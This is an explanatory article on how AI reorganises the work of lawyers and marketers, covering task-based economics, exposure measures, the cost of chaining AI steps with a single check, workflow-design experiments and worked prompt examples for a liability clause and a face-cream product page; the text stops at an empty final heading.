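# How AI reorganises the work of lawyers, marketers and similar roles without removing the need for their skill

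## What it means to reorganise a role around AI

Reorganising a role around AI means changing which parts of the work people do, which parts AI does and in what order, while the role itself continues. A lawyer who used to write the first draft of a contract now tells an AI system what the contract has to achieve, corrects the draft it produces and negotiates the terms with the other side. The lawyer spends less time drafting but still needs to know what a good contract contains in order to notice that the draft puts no cap on the client's liability, or that two clauses contradict each other. Similarly, a copywriter can ask for fifty versions of an advertisement in the time it used to take to write one, but still has to know which of them will sell.

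The lawyer or the copywriter may not be better off as a result. The lawyer may use the saved hours to handle more contracts, but the firm may instead give the checking to someone lower-paid or employ fewer lawyers. Economists have spent more than twenty years building tools to tell these cases apart, and those tools depend on a few precisely defined terms.

### Steps, tasks and jobs

A step is the smallest unit of work in a process, such as finding a precedent (an earlier contract to use as a model) or writing one clause. A task is one or more steps that one worker is responsible for completing. A job, or role, is the set of tasks an employer assigns to one worker. A workflow is the order in which steps happen and work passes from one person or tool to the next.

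*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steps from tasks. Without AI the distinction hardly matters, and most older economics papers use "task" for both. It starts to matter when software finds the precedent, fills in the clauses and assembles the document in one run, so that a lawyer who had several tasks now has one, checking the result. Economists call such a run of neighbouring AI steps with a single check at the end an AI chain. A step inside the chain is automated if no person checks its result directly, while a step that AI carries out and a person specifies and checks is AI-assisted. Restructuring means changing which steps people do, in what order and in which job, while the role continues.

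Expertise is scarce knowledge or skill that a task requires and that most workers lack. Autor and Thompson (2025) stress in *Expertise* that it both earns higher pay and keeps out people who do not have it. Whether a skill counts as expertise also depends on the job. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so a tool that proofreads well helps the professor and may hurt the assistant.

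### The task-based view of work

By the 1990s economists knew that firms and industries with more computers employed more graduates, but they couldn't explain why. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, found an explanation by studying tasks instead of workers. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with calculation or record-keeping, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down. This distinction drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Computers replaced people in routine tasks and made people more productive in nonroutine tasks that involve solving problems or dealing with others. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included legal writing and persuading or selling, which are central to law and marketing.

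Their model fits on one line:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C add together, computer capital can replace routine labour one for one. N multiplies the whole, so more computing makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive. When the price of computing falls, firms buy more of it, the wage for routine work falls with that price, and the wage for nonroutine work rises. If β is one half, halving the price of computing quadruples the routine input per unit of nonroutine labour and doubles the nonroutine wage.

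Autor and his co-authors tested the idea on American data for 1960 to 1998. Shifts in tasks explained 60% of the estimated rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name. Jobs were therefore already being restructured on a large scale decades ago, in the way the contract lawyer's job is now.

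The list of tasks is not fixed, however. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe three forces. Automation takes tasks away from labour (displacement). It also raises productivity, which can increase demand for workers in tasks that have not been automated. And new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which brings labour back into production (reinstatement). These forces do not necessarily balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

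The long-run record on new work is more encouraging. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But they caution that the people who gain from new expertise are usually not those whose expertise has just lost its value.

Generative AI still takes some tasks and raises the value of others, as the 2003 account described, but that account's map of which tasks are safe is out of date. In 2003, very few computer technologies could form a persuasive argument, because a programmer had to spell out every rule. Modern AI learns from examples, so it can pick up rules that nobody has written down, and it now drafts clauses and sales emails in seconds. At least part of legal writing has moved from work that computers help with to work they can do themselves. A lawyer can no longer assume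 that "nonroutine" work is safe, and has to ask which parts of it AI can now do.

### Why exposure does not predict what happens to a job

Researchers most often approach that question by measuring exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anybody uses it for them. The standard test comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, led by a team at OpenAI. It counts a task as exposed if access to the AI system would cut the time the task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. By that test, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), 80% of American workers were in jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in jobs with at least half exposed. More recent indices refine the calculation. The one in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) weights each task by its approximate share of working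 time, and comes with the warning that the result is not the share of an occupation that AI will automate.

A made-up example shows why the warning is needed. Suppose a lawyer spends 35% of the week drafting, 20% researching, 30% negotiating and 15% advising clients. If AI halves the time needed for drafting and research, 55% of the job is exposed and more than a day a week is freed. The 55% figure is not enough to predict what happens next.

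Whether a firm can keep all its lawyers busy depends partly on demand. If the hours needed for each contract fall from ten to six, clients must order two-thirds more contracts to fill the same hours. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites the Jevons paradox, in which people buy so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total use of the resources behind it rises. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons saw this when more efficient engines led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper legal work may likewise increase demand enough to raise employment. But a company that signs forty supply contracts a year may have no use for sixty-seven, however little they cost.

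The tasks that remain also matter. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but Autor and Thompson found that pay rose for the accounting clerks, who kept the harder tasks, and fell for the inventory clerks, who kept the easier ones. The order of the tasks matters too. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), two jobs with the same average exposure to AI can fare differently if the exposed tasks in one follow one another, or if a task that AI cannot do holds up all the others.

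Exposure scores have weaknesses even as measures of what AI can do. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that the scores capture technical feasibility but leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social conditions that determine whether and how fast a firm adopts a tool. The scores also vary with the scorer. Lund and colleagues cite a replication by Yin and colleagues in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 test, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Eloundou and colleagues themselves doubted whether a list of tasks can fully describe an occupation. Such lists tend to omit judgement, trust and the links between tasks, which are a good part of a lawyer's or marketer's job.

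Exposure scores are still useful for identifying which jobs AI could restructure. AI is unlikely to change a job much if none of its tasks are exposed, but it could change a job with many exposed tasks a great deal. Finding out whether and how that restructuring happens requires other evidence.

### Three outcomes

That evidence can point to three different outcomes, and much of the argument about AI and professional work comes from running them together.

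Optimists describe an outcome in which employers restructure the role and the skill keeps its value. A contract lawyer, for example, drafts less, negotiates more and handles more clients, and firms still pay for people who know contract law. Signs of this outcome would be that pay does not fall for people with the skill and that job advertisements still require it.

Alternatively, AI can reduce the skill the job requires. If the AI draft is good enough, a less qualified employee with a checklist can approve it, and the job no longer needs a lawyer. The signs are looser entry requirements and lower pay, possibly with more people in the job than before. People already in the job lose, though clients may gain a good deal. Autor and Thompson sketch the medical version, in which diagnostic AI lets nurse practitioners do work that only doctors used to do, doctors' pay may fall, and rural patients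 get better care.

Thinning in this sense is a change in what the job requires, which is different from a worker losing a skill through lack of practice. An Israeli lawyer in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* worries about losing skill. The lawyer uses AI to review contracts and asks, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" Each problem can worsen the other, but a lawyer can also lose skill in a job that still requires full competence, and that may be the more dangerous combination.

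The remaining possibility is that firms employ fewer people. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews the company conducted at 58 businesses that use its AI model, Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. Because the interviews cover only one vendor's customers, they cannot show how common any of this is across the economy, but they do show why a count of layoffs would miss much of the effect.

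These outcomes can occur together. Accounting clerks' expertise gained value and their pay rose, but their numbers fell. The effects can also differ within a profession. Writing a first draft is supporting work for a senior lawyer but nearly all a new lawyer has to offer, so a tool that writes first drafts may make the senior lawyer more valuable and the new lawyer less valuable. Autor and Thompson make this argument about senior and junior software engineers.

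Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found several of these effects in a single firm. As AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision) spread through the company, it processed more contracts, closed more sales per representative and produced more code per person. Junior technical positions made up a smaller share of its hiring, and hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical domain expertise. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it builds the tools and has moulded its work around them, but the last finding counts against the view that professional skill simply survives. Perhaps judgement survives, though it is far from clear how much judgement a person can have about contracts without knowing a lot about them.

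### Three senses of "augmentation"

People who expect the skill to keep its value usually say AI will "augment" workers, but researchers use that word in at least three senses.

In its Economic Index, a running study of how people use Claude, Anthropic counts a conversation as augmentation when the person learns something, works through a draft in several rounds or gets feedback, and as automation when the person delegates the work. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that just over half of conversations on Claude.ai were augmentation, while automation dominated traffic from other companies' programs.

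Augmentation can also refer to the content of a job. In this sense, AI augments marketers if it takes over some of their tasks and they pick up new ones, such as reviewing AI copy against advertising rules. The labour-market sense concerns employment and pay. Strictly speaking, a role shows an augmentation pattern only if AI raises what its workers can produce, new tasks appear, and the workers' employment and pay stay steady or grow.

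Evidence of how people use AI in a conversation is not evidence of how their jobs are changing. A lawyer who spends an hour refining an indemnity clause with Claude counts as augmented in the conversation data, even if the firm has just cancelled its intake of trainees. A partner who delegates a whole draft counts as automating, even if the partner spends the free afternoon negotiating and earns more for it. In the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic acknowledged that it had lacked a view of Claude's effects outside the conversation and added a survey of users.

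Changes in job content don't reliably predict changes in pay either. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that Danish workers took on new AI-related tasks while their average earnings and hours stayed the same, to within 2%. Steady employment also can't tell us how AI has changed a job, since a profession may keep its numbers because business is good or because hardly anyone has started using the tools.

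### What the reorganised role demands

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates execution, which is producing a first version, from evaluation, which is judging whether that version is correct. AI mostly takes over execution, so the worker's time shifts to instructing, checking and workflow design. Instructing means stating the goal, the facts and the constraints precisely enough for the AI to produce something usable. Checking, or verification, means establishing that the output is correct and fit for use before anybody relies on it. Workflow design means deciding which steps AI takes, where a person looks at the result, and who that person is. Human attention limits all of this. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half the working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

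## Mapping a role's work and choosing which steps AI takes

To design a workflow around AI, someone first has to list the steps in the order people actually do them, including steps missing from job descriptions, such as copying prices from an email into a schedule. For each step, the designer then estimates how long it takes by hand, how likely a single AI attempt is to produce a usable result, and how long a person needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt. The designer can use these estimates to decide whether each step should be manual, AI-assisted or automated.

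Good estimates are hard to get. A team can measure the AI's success rate by running it on old files where they already know what a good result looks like, but a small sample gives only a rough figure. If 18 of 20 files come out well, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 97%. A high rate on ordinary work can also mislead. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, notes that success on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. Suppose a legal team handles 100 contracts a month. Ninety take an hour each, and ten awkward ones take six hours each. An AI system that does the 90 perfectly and fails on the ten has a 90% success rate, but it removes only 60% of the work.

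### What a chain of AI steps costs

For a single step, AI is worth using if instructing it and checking its output, including repeat attempts, takes less time than doing the step by hand. But the largest saving comes from joining steps together, which is missed when each step is decided separately.

In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a firm has to get through a fixed sequence of steps with as little human time as possible. An AI attempt at a step succeeds with probability q, and a person repeats the attempt until it works. If instructing and checking one attempt takes t minutes, the step costs t/q minutes on average. In an AI chain, a person checks only the last result, so a chain of n steps costs

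expected time = t_last / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t_last is the time to instruct the AI and check the final step, and the q's are the success probabilities of all the steps in the chain. The top of the fraction holds a single check, however many steps the chain has. Adding a step makes a failed run more likely, because it multiplies in another probability, but it adds no checking time of its own. In this sense checking is a fixed cost of the chain. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who reads a report drafted by AI. Reading it takes as long if AI also ran the analysis behind it as it does if AI only wrote the text. The report is just less likely to be right.

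In a made-up example, a lawyer prepares a short supply contract in three consecutive steps: finding a suitable precedent, filling in the parties, prices and dates, and adapting the clauses to the client's position. Each step takes 30 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI and checking one attempt takes 10 minutes, whether the attempt covers one step or all three, and the lawyer reruns any attempt that fails. The table shows the lawyer's expected time in minutes.

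| Arrangement | 90% success per step | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Three AI steps, each checked | 33 | 50 | 60 |
| Two steps in a chain, one separate | 23 | 44 | 60 |
| One chain of three | 14 | 46 | 80 |

When the AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, chaining all three steps is by far the best arrangement, even though more than a quarter of runs fail. At 50%, only one run in eight succeeds, and the lawyer does better to check every step. The full chain beats three separate checks once the success rate passes about 58%, but between 50% and 62% the best arrangement is to chain two steps and check the other separately. It therefore makes sense to lengthen the chain gradually as the AI becomes more reliable.

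Now suppose the lawyer has the agreed terms to hand and can fill in the parties, prices and dates in 8 minutes. Using AI for that step takes 11 minutes of the lawyer's time at 90% success, so the lawyer is better at it. But if the lawyer does this middle step by hand and uses AI separately for the other two, the whole job takes 30 minutes, because breaking the chain adds a second check. The chain of three still takes 14 minutes. It would be faster even if the AI got the middle step right only half the time, since it would then take 25 minutes.

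This goes against the usual economic reasoning that each step should go to whoever is comparatively better at it. Demirer and colleagues prove that even when a person has a very large advantage at a step, leaving it to AI can take the least time overall, given the right neighbouring steps. In their numerical example, a person would keep two of three steps if each were assigned separately, and the work would take 35.4 units of time, compared with 15.6 if AI did all three in a chain.

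Most of that saving comes from the opening step, which takes 25 units to do by hand and also 25 to check. Once the step is part of the chain, nobody checks it, which saves the 25 units. This should worry a lawyer, because steps that take as long to check as to do, such as confirming that a cited case supports the argument, are often the ones where a hidden mistake does the most damage.

A ten-step workflow has 10,946 possible arrangements, but Demirer and colleagues show that a designer can find the cheapest one without trying them all. The designer works out the cheapest way to complete the first step, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, reusing the earlier answers each time. For ten steps that means comparing 65 options, which a spreadsheet can do.

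### When a longer chain takes longer to check

The argument assumes that checking time does not grow with the length of the chain. Demirer and colleagues concede that it might, but argue that chaining would still save time as long as the extra checking for each added step took less time than doing that step separately.

In the contract example, the assumption can be well off without changing the result. At 90% success per step, the check on the three-step chain could take up to 24 minutes instead of 10 before three separate checks became just as fast. If the lawyer had to check each step in full, the check would take 30 minutes and the chain 41, which is slower than separate checks but still faster than the 90 minutes the work takes by hand.

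When each added step lengthens the check, longer chains take disproportionately more human time, because the longer check also has to be repeated more often. If the check always takes 10 minutes and each step succeeds 90% of the time, human time per step falls until the chain is nine or ten steps long. If each added step also adds three minutes of checking, human time per step is lowest at about four steps. A firm that assumes extra steps need no extra checking will therefore build chains that are far too long.

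Checking time grows when early mistakes are hard to see in the finished work. A lawyer who reads the finished contract will notice the wrong company name on the front page. But a summary of an advertising campaign reads just as smoothly if the AI pulled the figures for the wrong quarter, and the marketer can only find the mistake by going back to the data and redoing part of an earlier step. Omissions, such as a clause missing because the chosen precedent didn't include it, are even harder to catch because nothing on the page points to them.

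The formula also assumes that the person recognises every failure and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A tired checker misses errors, which makes the chain look more efficient than it is, because those errors surface later, perhaps with the client. An AI system that misunderstood the instructions once will probably misunderstand them again, so it is then quicker to correct the draft or the instructions than to rerun the chain.

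So it makes sense to end a chain where a person can judge the result by looking at it, and to add a check straight after any step whose mistakes will not show later. In the contract example, the lawyer could approve the precedent before the AI goes on to the other two steps. By the table's figures, this takes 23 minutes instead of 14, which is a reasonable use of time if it avoids building a contract on the wrong precedent.

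The same assumption affects whether the skill is still needed. In Demirer and colleagues' long-run analysis, where firms can redesign jobs, an automated step requires no human skill, and a chain requires only the skill to check its last result. A firm might then give the checking to one less skilled person. But if spotting mistakes in the earlier steps requires understanding those steps, the checker needs the skill for the whole chain. The model cannot determine which is true of contracts or marketing campaigns.

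### Clustered and scattered steps

Because one check can cover several neighbouring steps, the order of the work matters as well as its content. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two good steps come together, AI does both in one chain and the total falls to about 24.

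Burnham, in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, compares lecturing with tutoring. AI can take over much of a lecturer's preparation because it is done in advance. Tutoring involves the same kinds of work, but in small pieces as the tutor and student go back and forth, so a person is needed between them. For a lawyer, preparing for a negotiation is like lecturing in this respect, and the negotiation itself is like tutoring.

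Demirer and colleagues measure the difference with a fragmentation index. In the version they apply to real data, they merge every run of neighbouring exposed steps into one task, count the tasks that remain and divide by the original number of steps. Five steps score 1 if none is exposed and 0.8 if two neighbouring steps are exposed. If the two exposed steps are not neighbours, the score is 1 because nothing merges.

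To test their theory, they needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people were already using it for, and what order the steps came in. They took the first from human ratings of AI exposure and the second from data on real use of Claude. Both were linked to O\*NET, an American database that breaks more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. O\*NET does not record the order of the tasks, so they had a language model put them in order. They also used the Process Classification Framework, in which practitioners had recorded the steps of business processes such as procurement in sequence. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups. Its order is reliable, but its AI labels are weaker because they were copied from the most similar O\*NET task for each step. Only 4% of the steps were labelled as showing AI use, compared with 13% in O\*NET.

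AI use clusters in neighbouring steps. Runs of AI steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. These figures are small, but larger than those Demirer and colleagues got when they shuffled the data at random 1,000 times.

They then compared similar steps in different occupations. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a step if it also did the step immediately before or after. The gap shrank to between four and six points when they compared steps within the same occupation group or type of activity. AI use two steps away had no clear association after those adjustments.

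The effect of scattering is less certain. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done by AI, at a given level of exposure. In the occupations, the estimate was close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues reported a substantial effect in the occupations in the February 2026 version of the paper, but not in the October version. They suggest that the effect shows up only where the order of steps comes from people who do the work. That is plausible, but the business-process data, which has the better ordering, is also less reliably labelled.

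These results are all associations. The data record whether people used AI for a task, but not who checked what. Someone who uses AI for two neighbouring tasks and checks both carefully therefore looks the same in the data as someone running a chain. The tests support the idea that AI use spreads to neighbouring steps, but they are not direct evidence that firms are checking less.

### Thresholds and the productivity J-curve

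Chains help explain why improvements in AI can make little difference for a long time and then a large one. Demirer and colleagues give a two-step example in which one step is easy for AI and the other very hard, and AI's general quality ranges from 0 to 1. The firm does best without AI when quality is below 0.5, with AI doing only the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and with AI chaining both steps above that. The cost falls from 14 units to about 10 as quality rises from 0.5 to 0.92, then to 4 as quality reaches 1.

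A firm gets that last saving only if it changes its workflow. Suppose the lawyer in the contract example set up three separate checks when the AI was right half the time, and still uses them now that it is right 95% of the time. The job takes 32 minutes, when one chain would take 12. The lawyer misses out on most of the saving the better AI makes possible, and may well conclude that the new model is not much of an improvement.

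Economists call the wider pattern the productivity J-curve. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer brought modest gains at first, and large ones only once firms had reorganised production around them. The chain model does not produce the initial dip in the J, because costs in it never rise as AI improves, so the dip has to come from the expense and disruption of changing over. "Up until reaching that threshold, the costs of adopting AI dominate the gains," Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's co-authors, told Burnham. MIT Sloan reports that, in research on firms that adopted AI, short-term losses were largest at established firms. Older ones in particular struggled to keep up basic management practices such as tracking production targets. An old partnership with settled routines may have a harder time than a new firm with the same tools and kind of work.

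### Where the saved time goes

The chain model measures how many minutes AI saves, and *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) examines what people do with them. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and to a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, in which one badly done task can ruin a whole product. In such work the qualities of the tasks multiply, so a defective payment clause makes a contract bad even if the rest was brilliantly negotiated.

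Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. Multiplying the qualities together gives

output before automation = (a × h/n)ⁿ

If machines then do k of the tasks at a fixed quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the rest, and

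output after automation = θᵏ × (a × h/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a lawyer has four equally long tasks, each done at quality 1, and output is the product of the four qualities. AI takes over document review, which gives the lawyer a third more time for each of the other three tasks. Their quality rises by a third, and 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33 is about 2.4. Output therefore rises as long as the AI's document review is more than 42% as good as the lawyer's. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It is the most precise version of the hopeful claim that AI frees professionals for more valuable work.

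The figure of 2.4 is too optimistic, however, because quality in this version of the model rises in proportion to time without limit, and in most work it does not. A third more time spent on a negotiation may help a lot if the lawyer was unprepared and not at all if the other side has already agreed. The focus mechanism works where a shortage of attention limits quality.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude from the model that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may adopt AI in bundles instead of one task at a time. They also conclude that workers' income can rise when AI does part of the job, and that exposure scores that simply add up tasks overstate how many people AI will displace. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans cautions that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is a credible option for the firm.

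Imas explains why the automation of a job could end abruptly. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of a job's twenty tasks still needs a person for the other nineteen. If it spends the same amount to automate the last remaining task, it also saves the salary. So a worker's position could improve with every task that AI takes over, until few are left and the firm has a much stronger reason to automate the rest. A contract lawyer whose work has shrunk to approving drafts is closer to that point than one who also negotiates and advises.

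Software development offers a test of the bottleneck idea because its output is unusually easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers as they took up successive generations of AI coding tools. Coding activity, measured by saved changes to code, rose by a cumulative 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor substitute for the human work that has to go with it. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. The bottleneck had moved from writing code to the human work needed to turn it into a finished product, and perhaps also to finding users.

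### Workflow design as a skill

If the gains depend on reorganising the work, knowing how to reorganise it should be valuable. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested this in *Mapping AI into Production*, a randomised experiment with 515 fast-growing startups in a three-month accelerator programme. All the startups received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for it and technical training. In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, Nielsen explains that the groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop, where the control group studied standard methods for building a startup and the treated group studied how other firms had reorganised production around AI.

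FazeShift handles customers' unpaid invoices. The usual process had eight steps, and clerks carried information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift had AI run the whole sequence and left people to deal with the exceptions. Ranger first sold software testing as a manual service. Its founder learned from that work which steps were routine and only then automated them. Gamma, which makes presentation software, let a single product manager do what had taken a team, but its people then took on the new task of designing tests of whether the AI's changes improved the product.

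The treated firms found 44% more uses for AI than the control firms, averaging 8.8 against 6.1. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, describes one participant that built an AI process for classifying tenders, checking compliance and pricing bids. It had no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks.

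These are striking results for an hour a week of case studies, and because firms were assigned at random, it is hard to attribute them to better firms simply using more AI. Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, though, so a few very successful firms probably account for much of the average. Buteau notes in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that the participants were early-stage firms that can change how they work over a weekend, and that the results cover only ten weeks. Nielsen concludes that profit from AI comes from redesigning workflows and not from speeding up tasks, but the experiment doesn't show that much. The treated firms also found more places to use AI, and nobody can say how much of the gain came from that and how much from redesign.

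The outcome for workers is mixed. The treated firms grew faster and their existing staff produced more, but their demand for labour did not change. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment than the control group. These results don't transfer directly to a law firm, which already has a large staff and cannot count on its clients wanting twice as much legal work.

Still, the experiment shows that access to AI and technical training are not enough, and that people can learn the missing part, which is discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production. Kim and colleagues call this the mapping problem. In law or marketing, solving it takes knowledge of the work itself. A workflow designer who has never drafted a contract cannot estimate how often the AI's clauses are fit to use, or tell which mistakes will be invisible in the final draft and which steps can be reordered. An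 experienced lawyer knows that the limit on liability nearly always needs a decision from the client, and can get that decision before drafting starts so that the AI's steps run without interruption.

It is less clear who benefits from this knowledge. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces the productivity gains from AI investment to organisation capital, the durable, firm-specific knowledge that people build up by doing the work. A lawyer who designs a good workflow has a valuable skill, but the workflow stays with the firm when the lawyer leaves.

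### Signs of a badly drawn workflow

The most common sign is that people work faster but the firm finishes no more work than before. Nielsen calculates that if a workflow has ten equally long steps and AI doubles the speed of one, the whole workflow takes 5% less time. If drafts then wait for the one partner who can approve them, even that 5% disappears, and faster drafting only lengthens the queue. The designer should try to shorten the partner's check or share it with others before speeding up anything else.

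Another sign is people moving information between tools, as the clerks did before FazeShift rebuilt the process. Whenever somebody copies an AI result from one program and pastes it into another, a chain could do that step instead. Sometimes a person should stay there to look at the result, but often the only reason for the manual step is that nobody has connected the programs.

Frequent reruns usually mean that a step in the chain is too hard for the AI. "That single task is going to undermine the entire operation," Shahidi told Burnham. The remedy is to move that step to the beginning or end of the chain, or to give it back to a person. If the checker keeps returning to the sources to repair the same early mistake, the chain needs a check nearer where the mistake begins.

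Having no reruns at all is suspicious too. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time should produce a faulty result in about 27 of 100 runs. If the checker has approved all 100, the AI may be better than the designer estimated, or the checker may have stopped reading the output.

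## Writing instructions for the AI

The instructions a person gives an AI system, called the prompt, affect how often its output is usable, and therefore how often somebody has to check and rerun it. In the three-step contract example, raising the success rate of each step from 60% to 90% cut the lawyer's time on a full chain from 46 minutes to 14. A better model or a better prompt can raise that rate.

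A complete prompt states the work's purpose, readers and limits, the documents and examples to work from, the form of the result, and what counts as finished. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) uses "prompt engineering" to mean specifying the task and expected behaviour, and "context engineering" to mean choosing and organising the information the AI receives. A lawyer or marketer usually does both at once.

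Some of what people put in prompts is only wording, such as politeness, capital letters or telling the AI that it is a world-class expert. The rest is information about the job. A rough test for information is whether it would help a capable new colleague who had never seen the file, as the client's insurance limit would.

### A clause drafted to a playbook

A playbook is a client's written list of acceptable terms, often with a preferred position and a fallback for each. In this made-up example, a lawyer acts for a company that sells refrigeration units to a supermarket chain and needs a clause limiting the company's liability if the units fail. A poor prompt would be:

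> You are a world-class commercial lawyer. Please draft a strong limitation of liability clause for a supply contract in favour of the supplier.

The result will probably be fluent, but the AI has to guess which law applies, how high the limit should be and what the buyer has already refused. A better prompt comes with the contract and the playbook attached:

> Draft a clause limiting the liability of our client, the supplier, in the attached contract. Both companies are English and English law applies. The buyer's in-house lawyer will read the draft, and has already rejected our standard clause because it ruled out claims for spoiled food. Follow section 7 of the playbook. Cap total liability in each contract year at that year's price. Let the buyer claim the cost of spoiled food within the cap, but exclude lost profits. Do not use the playbook's fallback cap of 150% in this draft. Do not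 limit liability for fraud or for death or injury caused by negligence. Put the cap and the exclusion in separate sub-clauses, and use the contract's defined terms. Check whether the indemnity in clause 12 falls inside the cap. Return the clause on its own, then a separate note to me listing every departure from the playbook and anything the documents leave open. You have finished when the clause meets each point in section 7 or the note explains why it does not.

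Any careful person could have written the sentences about the reader and the form of the answer, but the others needed a lawyer. English law does not let a supplier limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a court can refuse to enforce other limits that it considers unreasonable. Putting the cap and the exclusion in separate sub-clauses improves the chance that the cap survives if a court rejects the exclusion. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses, can make the cap almost worthless if the cap doesn't apply to it. Without the sentence about the fallback, the AI could follow the playbook and still open at 150%, so the client would have made its main concession before the negotiation started.

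AI drafts go wrong on points like these. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), which presents a method for testing AI drafting across 22 types of clause, warns of liability caps that lack necessary exceptions and clauses that choose the wrong courts. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a study of AI for Japanese law, several models were given a scenario and one clause from the other side, and had to list the risks, the points to negotiate and a revised wording. Anthropic's Claude Opus covered 47.5% of the points on checklists drawn from official commentary, and the open models covered 17% to 27%. Lawyers evidently look for many points that the models' answers leave out. The study did not test how much including the checklist in the prompt would improve coverage.

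### A product page with permitted claims

The marketing equivalent of a playbook is a set of brand rules and a list of claims that the company can support. Suppose, again as a made-up example, that a marketer needs a web page for a face cream. The poor prompt:

> Write an engaging, premium-sounding product page for our new moisturiser. Make it really persuasive and highlight the benefits for dry skin.

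And a better one:

> Write the product page for our unscented face cream. The readers have dry skin and have given up on richer creams because they feel greasy. We want them to try the 30 ml size. Use only the claims on the attached list and keep their wording. "Hydrates for up to 24 hours" applies to the cream, not the lotion. Do not state or imply that the cream treats eczema or any other condition, and do not quote customer reviews that do. Take the size, price and ingredients from the attached product sheet. Mention in the first two lines that the cream has no scent, because most customers who return it expected a scent. Use short sentences, no exclamation marks and no comparisons with competitors. The two attached pages have the right tone, but their claims are out of date. Write a headline of up to 60 characters and 120 words of text. Then list each claim beside the entry that supports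 it, and remove any claim that has no supporting entry.

The poor prompt makes the AI likely to write that the cream cures dry skin, because that is the most persuasive claim. If a company claims that a cosmetic treats a disease, the product can legally count as a medicine, and the same can happen if the company puts a customer's review making that claim on the page. The marketer also knows why people return the cream, which nobody could work out from the product sheet.

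Research systems for marketing copy rely on similar material. The one in *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) puts findings from earlier market research into the prompt, and the one in *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) adds current product data and the limits of each advertising channel. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (2026) describes AI that checks copy against compliance rules but does not automate extracting those rules, so a person still has to compile them.

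### Which parts of a prompt make a difference

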